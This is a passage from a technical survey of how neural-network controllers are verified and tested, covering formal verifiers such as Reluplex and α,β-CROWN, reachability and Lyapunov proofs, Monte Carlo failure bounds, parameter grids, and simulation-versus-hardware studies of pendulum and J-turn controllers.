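Some properties concern the network alone, such as its output staying in a given range for every input in a given box. Others concern the closed loop, such as no trajectory that starts in one set of states ever reaching another. Proving a closed-loop property also requires a model of the plant.

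The unstable plant x' = x + u from the previous section shows the difference. Two ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, can take the place of its tanh controller:

a = max(0, 5x + 1)

b = max(0, 5x − 1)

u = 1 − a + b

This network outputs −5x for x between −0.2 and 0.2, a constant −1 above that range and a constant 1 below it. It therefore applies its full correction of −1 for every x between 0.2 and 2. This does not guarantee safety, because a plant that starts at x = 1.1 still diverges, as it did with the tanh controller.

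### Bounding the output of a two-neuron network

Suppose x lies between −0.9 and 0.9, and an engineer wants to prove that u stays between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic computes the lowest and highest possible values at each step of the network from those at the previous step. The quantity 5x + 1 lies between −3.5 and 5.5, so a lies between 0 and 5.5. Similarly, b lies between 0 and 3.5. The lowest possible u is then 1 − 5.5 + 0 = −4.5 and the highest is 1 − 0 + 3.5 = 4.5, so the proof fails.

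The true range is −1 to 1. The bounds are loose because the calculation treats a and b as independent. It combines a = 5.5, which requires x = 0.9, with b = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.2.

One remedy is to cut the input range into pieces and bound each piece separately. Ten pieces are enough to prove the requirement here. Another is to split by whether each neuron is active. If both are active, then u = 1 − (5x + 1) + (5x − 1) = −1, because the x terms cancel. If both are inactive, u = 1. If only the first is active, u = −5x with x between −0.2 and 0.2. The fourth combination is impossible because x would have to be both below −0.2 and above 0.2. The three possible cases give the exact range of u.

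| Method | Bounds on u |
|---|---|
| One interval | −4.5 to 4.5 |
| 10 equal pieces | −1.9 to 1 |
| 100 equal pieces | −1.09 to 1 |
| Split by neuron state | −1 to 1 (exact) |

The computation needed for both remedies grows quickly. Dividing each input's range into ten pieces produces 100,000 boxes for a network with five inputs, and 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the worst case is probably intractable for any algorithm.

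Practical tools try to split as little as possible. The verifier α,β-CROWN bounds each neuron with linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers, which preserves much of the cancellation between a and b. It then splits only the cases whose bounds are still too loose. It won the 2026 edition of the annual contest that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

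### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states through the closed loop. Suppose the controller updates its command every 0.1 seconds, so that to a good approximation the next state is 1.1x + 0.1u. The starting set is −0.9 to 0.9, and the requirement is that x never reaches 1 or −1. Each round of the analysis has three steps:

1. Bound the controller's output over the current set.
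2. Pass the set and these bounds through the plant model, and enclose the result in a simple shape.
3. Check whether the new shape touches the forbidden states.

If u can take any value between −1 and 1, the new set runs from −1.09 to 1.09 and the proof fails in the first round. This range is too wide because it pairs x = 0.9 with an outward push of 1, which the controller never commands there. Splitting the set at −0.2 and 0.2 removes such pairs. The part above 0.2 moves to between 0.12 and 0.89, the middle part shrinks to between −0.12 and 0.12, and the part below −0.2 moves to between −0.89 and −0.12. The whole set therefore moves to between −0.89 and 0.89.

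This set lies inside the starting set, so the same argument applies at every later step, and one round proves that x never reaches 1 or −1. Control theorists call such a starting set forward invariant. Without an invariant set, the analysis has to continue step by step up to a fixed time, and the overestimate can grow at each step. Tools reduce this overestimate by using shapes that store relations between variables. The tool CORA, for example, uses zonotopes, which are symmetric many-sided shapes, and can track the possible states of a car that has to keep a safe distance over some period.

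### Lyapunov functions on a bounded region

Reachability analysis has shown that the state stays in bounds but not that it returns to zero. A Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity V from the previous section, can prove both. For the example, V = x² is enough.

1. Choose a V that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else.
2. Choose a level c, which defines the region where V is at most c. Here c = 0.81 gives the region from −0.9 to 0.9.
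3. Prove that V is smaller after one step than before it, for every state in the region except the equilibrium.

Between −0.2 and 0.2, the next state is 0.6x, so V falls to 36% of its value. Between 0.2 and 0.9, the next state is x − 0.1(1 − x), which is positive and smaller than x, so V falls there too. Negative states behave symmetrically. Since V falls throughout the region, the state cannot leave it and must approach zero. At x = 1.1, the next state is 1.11 and V rises, so no proof of this kind can extend past 1.

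Step 3 requires a bound on a function over a set, which is what network verifiers compute. The difficulty is finding a V that works for a realistic plant. Researchers often train a second network to serve as V, and the verifier then treats the plant, controller and V as one large function.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known case in this field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance controller that advises an unmanned aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that it is clear of conflict. Its developers had used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified avionics. In an early prototype, researchers replaced the table with 45 networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds), 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers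 and one output per advisory. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests cannot rule out faulty advice between the tested points.

Katz and colleagues wrote Reluplex to close this gap. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. The program searches for an input that violates the requirement, and during the search it lets a ReLU unit's input and output disagree for a while. It repairs these disagreements one at a time and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after five repairs. After splits on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often settled all the others. A selection of the results follows, with times summed over the networks:

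| Requirement | Networks | Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, never advise "clear of conflict" (first of two versions) | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
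| If the vertical separation is large, never advise a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", advise only that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 |

The counterexample was an input at which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Signs of this discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Verification also took longer for larger sets. For one input, proving that the advice stays the same within a box of half-width 0.01 took six seconds, while a half-width of 0.1 took four hours.

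These properties concern only the networks and include no model of how two aircraft move, so proving them does not show that following the advice prevents a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested checking this by combining their method with an earlier closed-loop analysis of the lookup table. Stress testing of collision-avoidance logic, which a later section covers, simulates whole encounters.

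### What current verifiers can handle

The verification competition still uses the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 combinations of network and property. Some of the original runs took days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that each combination had a limit of 116 seconds in 2026. Eight teams took part in the 2025 contest, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 contest ranked 13 tools.

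Several of the 2026 problems come from control. Except for ACAS Xu's, the time limits below are averages calculated from each problem set's total.

| Problem set | Question | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Does a Lyapunov function prove a quadrotor's loop stable? | 6 | 275 | About 30 s |
| cersyve | Does a safety certificate hold over the whole state space? | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | About 90 s |
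| ACAS Xu | Is the advice right in a stated region? | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s |
| LinearizeNN | Does a camera-based taxiing controller stay close to a simpler model? | 4 | 203,000 | 15 min |
| VGGNet16 | Does an image keep its label when pixels change? | 150,000 | 138 million | 20 min |

Tools in the contest have to determine what networks can output for a given set of inputs, not follow a closed loop over time. LSNC-ReLU and cersyve put closed-loop questions into that form by building the plant model into the network. These loops are tiny compared with the image classifier, but they are not necessarily easier to verify, because a cersyve certificate has to hold across the entire state space, while the classifier is checked only for small changes to individual images.

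The pendulum study from the previous section, *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, reports the computing time such a proof can take. Its loop has four states: the pendulum's angle, its angular speed, and two values stored in the controller. The controller has eight ReLU units, and V is a quadratic function multiplied by a correction from a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. During training, the program searches for states that violate the proof conditions and adjusts the controller and V to remove the violations. After training, α,β-CROWN searches for the largest level of V at which the proof succeeds.

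| Loop with uncertain motor strength | Certified area (rad · rad/s) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.80 | 2 seconds |
| α,β-CROWN, before training | 6.0 | 21 minutes |
| α,β-CROWN, after training V only | 7.1 | 106 minutes |
| α,β-CROWN, after training V and controller | 8.1 | 115 minutes |

These times are for a single desktop computer with a fast graphics card. In a second experiment, with a disturbance torque instead of uncertain motor strength, the search found no counterexamples up to an area of 13.1, and the proof covered an area of 12.5, so the bounds reduced the provable area only slightly in this example. However, the proof leaves out a small ball around the equilibrium, where a strict inequality cannot hold. It also covers only a box that the researchers find by sampling the region and adding a small margin, so it is complete only if that box contains the whole region.

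### Canopy: a verifier inside the training loop

A failed proof usually does little to help a developer improve the controller. *Canopy* addresses this problem for congestion controllers, which set the congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit on a network connection at once. The details below come from its first version, which Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) present in *C3*.

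C3 starts from Orca, a learned controller that periodically multiplies the window chosen by a conventional algorithm, TCP Cubic, by a factor between ¼ and 4. Yang and colleagues set two requirements and trained a separate controller for each:

- Performance: if normalised queuing delays have recently all been at least 0.75, the window must not grow. If they have all been at most 0.25, it must not shrink.
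- Robustness: an error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

At each training step, the verifier replaces the measured delay with the range given in the requirement and splits that range into five pieces. It then propagates intervals through the network, as in the two-neuron example, to bound the new window. The verifier's score is the share of the resulting interval that meets the requirement. If delays are long and the window could change by anything from −4 to +6 packets, 40% of that interval complies and the score is 0.4. A score of 1 means the requirement is proved. The training reward weights this score at 25% and Orca's ordinary reward at 75%.

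The score imperfectly measures how close a controller is to being verified. An interval entirely outside the permitted range scores zero no matter how far outside it is, so small improvements there don't change the score. Loose bounds also lower the score of a controller that behaves correctly.

For evaluation, the researchers used 50 pieces at every decision and counted how many they could prove. The ranges cover recorded and artificial network conditions with small and large buffers.

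| Performance requirement | Pieces proved, Orca | Pieces proved, C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long delays: do not enlarge the window | 24–44% | 54–69% |
| Short delays: do not shrink the window | 14–43% | 67–75% |

All 50 pieces passed in 50–66% of C3's decisions for long delays and 62–71% for short ones. For the robustness requirement, all 50 passed in 44–70% of C3's decisions, compared with less than 5% of Orca's. Training with the verifier clearly helped, but a large share of C3's decisions still had no complete proof.

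The worst case in these certificates is also limited to changes in delay, with throughput, packet loss and the other inputs fixed at the values measured at that moment. Each certificate covers a single decision and does not model the network path, so it does not bound how long a queue can become. Testing is needed to show whether the controller performs better in use, and the section on emulators reports its scores under adversarial tests.

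### When the plant differs from the model

A proof about a closed loop applies only to the plant model it uses. In the ReLU example, if the actuator delivers only 85% of the commanded push, the state moves from x = 0.9 to 0.905 and keeps growing, although the proof covered 0.9. Real studies also simplify the plant. The quadrotor model in LSNC-ReLU is a small network trained to approximate the equations of motion, and the pendulum study replaces continuous motion with steps of 0.01 seconds.

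The usual reply is to include the uncertainty in the statement to be proved. If the actuator may deliver anything from 85% to 115% of the command, the region from −0.8 to 0.8 is still invariant, because no state in it can move further out than 0.795. Including the uncertainty makes the certified region smaller. The pendulum study treats motor strength this way, and the disk-margin certificates of the previous section do the same for gain and phase. The proof then covers errors that an engineer can name and bound, but not effects that nobody thought of.

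The proof also no longer applies if the plant leaves the bounded set of states. The control computer can check for this during operation and switch to a conventional backup controller, provided the sensors are accurate and the backup can still recover the system.

### Camera images

The set of states is easy to specify for speeds and angles but much harder for images. No simple formula describes all the pictures a camera might take from two metres left of a taxiway's centre line. A box around one picture, which lets each pixel vary within a fixed range, mainly contains versions with slightly altered pixels, whereas a shadow or wet tarmac changes many pixels together. Defining the set by physical causes, such as camera movement, can also produce very small sets. In one competition problem on indoor robots, the permitted camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

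The LinearizeNN problem places an image generator in front of the controller, so the combined network takes four inputs instead of pixels: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The generator is a trained network that turns these into a camera image, which the controller takes as input. An engineer can state a range for each of the four inputs, and the proof then covers every image the generator can produce within those ranges. Tests with real images are needed to check whether these include the images a real camera will take.

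### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Many verifiers model the controller in exact real arithmetic, but the deployed controller rounds after every operation. For x above 0.2, the example network's output is −1 in exact arithmetic, but rounding in a and b can make the computed output slightly lower. A proof that u never falls below −1 then doesn't hold for the running program. Engineers can allow for this by proving a requirement that is stricter than the one they need by a margin larger than the possible rounding error. Some tools, such as PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor, include rounding in their bounds.

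Verifiers also make rounding errors. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues state that this does not guarantee a correct answer. Rounding also affects the competition's results. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions for a violation only to within a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to meet the original conditions exactly, in a fixed reference program, to overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details.

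Programming mistakes can also cause a verifier to give wrong answers. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and it includes problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples to catch faulty tools. An entry can also report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox, for example, can do so after sampling and optimisation alone, and its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound. A stronger safeguard is a verifier that outputs a proof that a separate program can check, which Katz and colleagues named as a goal in 2017.

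## Random sampling and parameter grids in simulation

A simulation test needs only a plant model that runs, so engineers can use it on a controller of any size, including one whose internals they cannot inspect. Verifiers need a mathematical description of the whole control loop and can so far handle only small loops. But simulation gives weaker conclusions than verification. Random sampling estimates how often a controller fails, and a parameter grid shows only what the controller did at the chosen points.

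### What a count of failures supports

In a Monte Carlo test, the tester draws the conditions for each run at random from a stated probability distribution, simulates the closed loop and counts the failures. For the drone, each run might have a random payload, delay, wind and starting height, and a run fails if the drone leaves its 20-centimetre band.

Suppose the controller fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, every p for which this chance is below 5%. The upper limit on the failure rate therefore satisfies

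(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

Showing with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If each run is a ten-second drone flight, that is 83 hours of flying. Simulating these flights on one processor would take four to eight hours at the speeds Yuan and colleagues report for their simulator. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number of runs only by half, to about 46,000, but showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. The next section covers methods for estimating rare failures with fewer runs.

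A test with k failures still gives an upper limit on the failure probability p. This limit, known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. Under the deployment rule in *CORE-RL* (2026), a policy qualifies only if the bound is no higher than a chosen tolerable failure rate. For a tolerable rate of 1 in 10,000, a policy that fails once needs about 47,400 runs to qualify, and one that fails twice needs about 63,000.

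All these numbers assume independent runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, warns that real trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. Simulated runs can be correlated too. If the simulator is deterministic, repeating 100 random conditions 300 times each gives 30,000 runs but only 100 independent results.

### A bound for one distribution

The limit of 3/n holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose the tester draws payloads up to 150 grams and winds up to 5 metres per second, uniformly and independently, and the controller fails only when the payload exceeds 148.5 grams and the wind exceeds 4.95 metres per second. Each condition holds in 1% of runs, so the failure rate in the test is 1 in 10,000. An operator who always flies with a full payload at the wind limit would see a failure on every flight.

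A tester can sometimes extend the bound to a different distribution. If no condition is more than ten times as common in service as in the test, the failure rate in service is at most ten times the rate in the test. The 30,000 runs then support a limit of 1 in 1,000. The runs give no limit for conditions that the test never draws, such as a 200-gram payload. The bound also holds only for the simulator's equations, so it does not cover the reality gap.

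### Stopping early without cheating

Testers often look at results as they arrive, and this can invalidate the confidence calculation. Suppose a tester plans 30,000 runs, sees one failure, and extends the test to 47,400 runs, which is enough for a test that allows one failure. Each number is correct if the length of the test is fixed in advance. But a controller with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 now has two chances to pass, 5% at the first stage and another 2.6% at the second, so the real confidence is about 92% rather than 95%.

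Sequential tests set their thresholds so that the error rate stays correct even when the tester decides during testing whether to continue. Much of the recent work compares two robot policies, where samples are small and differences are hard to detect. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy (at 5% significance and 80% power), according to *Physical AI*, while robotics researchers often run 10 to 60. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test for such comparisons that needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods.

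STEP uses only success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to partial credit, such as the share of a task that the robot completes. Their test, N-SCORE, keeps a running number X that starts at 1. After each pair of trials it multiplies X by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policy, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore stop as soon as X reaches 20 and conclude that the new policy is better. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight straight pairs in which only the new policy succeeds are enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 26. On existing robot data, N-SCORE saved up to 70% of the trials that a fixed-size test needed.

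### Statistical verification during training

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds random testing into the training of a controller. The program trains a policy on a small set of scenarios and then tests it on new random ones. It adds any scenario in which the policy fails to the training set and trains again. It stops when a policy passes a whole round of new scenarios. This establishes, with 99% confidence, that the policy violates its requirements in at most 1% of scenarios.

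By the formula above, this takes 459 runs without a failure. The paper reports well over 1,000 consecutive passes. The extra runs also help because the loop tests one policy after another, which gives bad policies repeated chances to pass by luck. A policy that fails 1% of the time would pass 1,000 runs in a row only about once in 23,000 attempts.

Curcio and colleagues applied the same check to 25 pre-trained policies from a public collection, which control simulated walking and hopping robots, and 19 failed. The check covered only safety, such as not falling over. Researchers usually report the average reward of such policies over 5 to 10 random seeds, which is far too few runs to reveal falls in a few per cent of starts. Curcio and colleagues also claim that their own humanoid policy never falls, whatever its initial state. Their test supports only the weaker claim that it falls from at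 most 1% of the starts in the sampled distribution.

In August 2026, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo applied the method to real robots in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*. They begin with a region of starting states in which a simple linear controller is provably stable, if the linear model is right. They train and verify a neural policy for that region, enlarge the region along one axis, and repeat. If no policy passes verification for the larger region, the program returns to the previous region and tries another axis.

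The final regions were 6.14 times the original size for a cart that balances a pole and 224 times for a quadrotor. The quadrotor's figure is a volume in twelve dimensions, and each axis grew by only about 57% on average, as it did for the cart. The larger volume affects what the guarantee means, because the original region makes up less than half a per cent of the quadrotor's enlarged one. A policy could therefore fail everywhere in the original region and still fail in under 1% of all scenarios. The paper rules this out by verifying the original region separately.

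Four reinforcement-learning policies trained for comparison all failed the check, with violation rates from 2.6% to 48% in the original regions. Their rewards had converged to similar values during training, so reward was a poor indicator of these failures.

The researchers compared two verified networks with the linear controller on the real machines, in still air and in front of a powerful fan. The network trained with sensor and actuator noise brought the cart to rest within about two seconds in every reported condition, while the linear controller usually took most of the 20-second run. That network also had the smallest average tracking error on the quadrotor, where the linear controller failed in the fan's wind.

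These hardware results are encouraging, but they don't test the verification itself, because the researchers did not deploy any networks that had failed it. Policies from the first training stage provide mixed evidence. Although they had passed the same check for the smaller region, one of the two pole-balancing policies failed to stabilise the pole, and neither quadrotor policy completed its course in a more detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for deployment. However, the later policies had also trained for longer, so the size of the region may not be the reason they did better.

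### Parameter grids

A random sample contains few extreme combinations. A tester who wants to see how behaviour changes across the operating domain can instead choose several levels of each parameter and run every combination. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Six parameters at five levels each require 15,625 runs, and ten levels each require a million. The bound for random sampling depends only on the number of runs, however many parameters vary.

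Varying one parameter at a time takes far fewer runs than a full grid: six parameters at ten levels each need 60. But it misses interactions like the one in the hand-written drone rule, where stronger motors shorten the delay the loop can tolerate.

The share of grid points that a controller passes does not measure how often it will fail in service, because every point counts equally, however rare the condition. The tester can also raise or lower the share by changing the grid's range. A controller that tolerates delays up to 20 milliseconds passes every point on a grid from 0 to 20 milliseconds, but only about half the points on a grid from 0 to 40.

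### A robustness score for a double pendulum

Some benchmarks condense a set of sweeps into one number. DFKI's *Controller Robustness* describes one for a double pendulum, two linked arms that a controller must swing up and balance with a motor at only one joint. The page belongs to a public leaderboard of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence*, give the version used in a 2024 competition, which averages six success rates:

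- Model errors: the simulator changes one physical parameter at a time, while the controller keeps the original values.
- Measurement noise: random errors in the velocity readings.
- Torque noise: random errors in the motor's torque.
- Motor response: in each time step the torque covers only a fraction k of the gap between its last value and the command, or overshoots if k is above 1.
- Delay: all measurements arrive late.
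- Disturbances: 50 random sequences of extra torque.

Each of the first five sweeps has 21 levels (for model errors, 21 per parameter), and the score is the share of successful swing-ups.

An average score can hide a weakness. *Velocity-History-Based Soft Actor-Critic Tackling IROS'24 Competition "AI Olympics with RealAIGym"* (2024) reports an average score of 0.905 for the version with the motor at the shoulder. The policy succeeded at every level of both kinds of noise and of motor response, but at only 81% of the delays. It survived about 70% of the random disturbances, a figure inferred here from the average.

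The competition also ran its finalists on a real pendulum, with ten attempts each. These are the results for the harder version, with the motor at the elbow:

| Controller | Robustness score in simulation | Successful attempts on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| HistorySAC | 0.75 | 1 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.73 | 8 |
| EvolSAC | 0.69 | 0 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.24 | 10 |

MC-PILCO had by far the worst score but did best on hardware. This is weaker evidence against the score than it looks, because the team retrained the controller on data from the real pendulum before the hardware round, so the score was for a different policy. The EvolSAC team could not attend and did no final tuning. AR-EAPO and HistorySAC make a better comparison because they had almost equal scores and very different results, although their teams may also have tuned them differently.

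### A stunt manoeuvre outside its training conditions

In a J-turn, a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. Engineers study it as a last resort for avoiding a collision. *ManeuverGPT* (Azdam, Doma and Arab, 2025) used language-model agents to learn J-turns in the driving simulator CARLA. The agents proposed a schedule of steering, throttle and brake commands, then revised it after seeing the result. The reported success rate was 90.11% for a sedan and 70.57% for a sports coupé, where success meant a final heading within 10 degrees of the target. These figures appear to include runs in which the agents were still revising the schedule.

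In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a learned policy under conditions beyond those used in training. The policy sets fixed commands for five phases and the conditions for switching between them, so feedback enters only through the switches. It was trained on dry asphalt from one initial state. For the test, they ran each of the 1,152 combinations in a six-dimensional grid once.

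| What varies | Values | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, with road friction | Clear (0.9), cloudy (0.9), fog (0.85), rain (0.6) | Physical change |
| Wait between placing the car and starting | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s | Physical change |
| Reverse speed at which steering begins | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s | Change to the policy's schedule |
| Heading change at which counter-steering begins | 75, 90, 105 degrees | Change to the policy's schedule |
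| Time of day | Day, night | Check of the test setup |
| Simulated time after the manoeuvre | 0, 5, 10 s | Check of the test setup |

A run had to meet two criteria. First, the car had to turn 180 degrees, plus or minus 10, while the J-turn controller was active. Second, it had to be nearly settled for the last half second, with a yaw rate (speed of rotation) of at most 20 degrees per second and a sideslip angle (the angle between where the car points and where it moves) of at most 15 degrees. The policy completed the turn in 215 runs (18.7%) and met both criteria in 195 (16.9%).

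| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turned less than 30 degrees | 299 | 26.0% |
| Turned between 30 and 170 degrees | 367 | 31.9% |
| Turned more than 190 degrees | 271 | 23.5% |
| Completed the turn but was still rotating or sliding | 20 | 1.7% |
| Met both criteria | 195 | 16.9% |

The success rate depended heavily on the physical conditions. No run succeeded after a wait of 0.5 seconds, probably because the simulated car was still bouncing on its suspension, while 17% to 27% of runs succeeded after longer waits. In rain, which had the least friction, 22.6% of runs succeeded, slightly more than the 20.1% in clear weather. Only 4.9% succeeded in fog, but the cars in those runs were already rolling when the manoeuvre began, so the cause of the low rate is unclear. Success rates did not differ between day and night, as expected.

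The policy's own switching thresholds mattered at least as much. Six of their twelve combinations produced no successes, and the best had a success rate of 56.2%. The two thresholds interact. Counter-steering later helped when steering began at 10 metres per second but prevented success when steering began at 6, so varying one threshold at a time would have been misleading.

This makes the fall from 90.11% to 16.9% hard to interpret. The weather can change on a real road, but the controller's schedule does not change with it. Varying the thresholds usefully shows how much a mistimed switch matters, but it also fills the grid with schedules that nobody would deploy. With the best combination, 54 of 96 runs succeeded. All 24 runs with the shortest wait failed, so the success rate for the other waits was 75%. Suspension that is still settling half a second after the simulator places the car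 is arguably an artefact too, although it does represent an unsettled start. The policy still appears sensitive to conditions that training held fixed, but much less so than the fall to 16.9% suggests.

The 16.9% figure also gives every grid point equal weight, so it does not estimate how often the policy would fail in traffic. The 1,152 runs are not independent either. Time of day and follow time had almost no effect, so the grid has only 192 distinct conditions, each with six nearly identical runs. The study covers one policy in one simulator, and without a second controller tested on the same grid, it cannot distinguish a poor policy from conditions in which any driver would fail.

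Chandra Shekar and colleagues also examined whether a search with fewer runs could replace the full grid. Their method starts at the corners of the grid (128 runs), then repeatedly halves the distance between a success and a failure (60 runs), probes the middle (32 runs), and tests all neighbours of each success (411 runs). Replayed on the stored results, it found 181 of the 195 successes in 631 runs, or 55% of the grid. It tried every level of every parameter but still missed two small pockets of success at high speed, so a tester who measured coverage by the levels tried would have wrongly considered the search complete.

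### The real car

The researchers then ran two J-turns with an instrumented Mini Cooper in an open parking lot. They chose a low reverse speed of about 6 metres per second, at which the simulation predicted the turn could succeed without bringing the car near its limits.

| Indicator | Real run 1 | Real run 2 | Successful simulated runs (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading change | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
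| Peak yaw rate | 40.0°/s | 127.8°/s | 150.0°/s |
| Peak lateral acceleration | 1.55 m/s² | 4.88 m/s² | 17.03 m/s² |
| Peak roll | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.25° |

The simulated and real cars both completed the turn, but the simulator produced several times the real sideways acceleration and only about a tenth of the real roll, although harder cornering makes a real car roll more. In runs under the training conditions, the simulated acceleration reached 4.9 times gravity, more than any tyre can produce on asphalt. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. Finding the fault required comparing the simulation with the road test.

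They conclude that heading change, sideslip and yaw rate adjusted for speed carry over from simulation to the real car. The evidence for the last two is thin. The researchers calculated the Mini's sideslip from its heading change instead of measuring it, assuming a constant direction of travel and folding the result into the range from −90 to 90 degrees. With this method, any car that turns by 180 degrees reaches a sideslip close to 90 degrees, so the agreement between 87.6 degrees on the road and about 85 in simulation is almost guaranteed by the calculation. Peak yaw rate divided by peak speed is roughly 7 and 23 for the real runs and 16 for the simulation. In the plot of the motions over time, the researchers also compressed the real turns to 1.5 seconds and rescaled their yaw rates. Both real runs were in a region where the simulation predicted that success was possible, so they did not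 test its predictions of failure.

### Who chooses the conditions and the criterion

Chandra Shekar and colleagues argue that a test should be independent of training, both by varying conditions that training held fixed and by using a pass criterion that does not come from the training objective. Their results support the second requirement. The simulator's built-in score measured only the final heading, much as the training objective did, and allowed errors of up to 25 degrees. The best pair of thresholds by this score had a 54.2% success rate. No run with that pair met the stricter criteria, because the car typically stopped turning at about 158 degrees and coasted the rest of the way after the controller had finished.

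Glossop ran into a related problem in her cart-pole sweeps. She used the same reward for training and testing and averaged it over the length of each run. At large disturbances, one controller scored higher than the others because it dropped the pole sooner. Glossop noticed this by looking at the runs themselves. She had also adjusted the disturbance levels by hand until they separated the controllers. This is reasonable for comparing controllers but would not show that any of them is fit for use.

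Developers who know how a controller will be tested can train it for that test. Wiebe and colleagues report that the MC-PILCO team in the pendulum competition knew the distribution of the disturbances and trained its policy on simulated disturbances drawn from that distribution. Success against such disturbances is little evidence of robustness to other kinds. In the hardware round, the controllers had no advance information about the timing and shape of the individual disturbances.

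If the tester knows little about the plant, an independently chosen grid may include states from which no controller could recover, such as x = 1.1 for the unstable plant with a limited actuator. Curcio and colleagues avoid this by starting from a region where a linear controller should work. Chandra Shekar and colleagues instead derive their grid from a hazard analysis. For each physical limit, such as tyre grip, they identify how the manoeuvre could exceed it, which command would cause this, and which conditions make that command more likely. Running a conventional controller on the same grid would be another safeguard.

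Who runs the test also matters. Aliasghar Arab co-wrote both J-turn studies, so the validation was independent of the training conditions but not of the method's developers. In a stricter test, the future operator would set the operating domain and pass criterion, and a separate tester would draw the conditions after the developers had frozen the policy. If the developers then retrain on the failures, those runs become training data, and the tester needs a new sample.

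## Automated search for failures

Unlike random sampling or a grid, an automated search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next conditions, so it can run more tests where the controller is close to failing. How much this helps depends mostly on how rare failures are and on how well the search can distinguish a near miss from a pass with a wide margin.

### Turning a requirement into a number

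A pass-or-fail verdict gives a search little guidance because it doesn't distinguish one successful run from another. Signal temporal logic, the formal language for requirements introduced earlier, also assigns each run a robustness value. The value is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run violates it, and its size is the margin by which the run does so.

Suppose a drone must always stay above 2 metres. At any moment the margin is h − 2, where h is the height. The word "always" selects the lowest margin of the whole flight. A flight whose lowest height is 2.3 metres therefore has a robustness value of 0.3, and one that dips to 1.9 metres has a value of −0.1. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* lists the rules for building longer requirements out of shorter ones:

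| Requirement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| Not A | The value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| Always A, during a period | The lowest value of A in that period |
| Eventually A, during a period | The highest value of A in that period |

For the hand-written drone rule and its 20-centimetre band, the robustness value is about 0.20 with no payload, 0.10 with 100 grams, 0.004 with 200 grams and −0.045 with 250 grams. A pass-or-fail test would show only three passes and a failure, whereas the steady fall in the robustness value directs the search toward heavier payloads.

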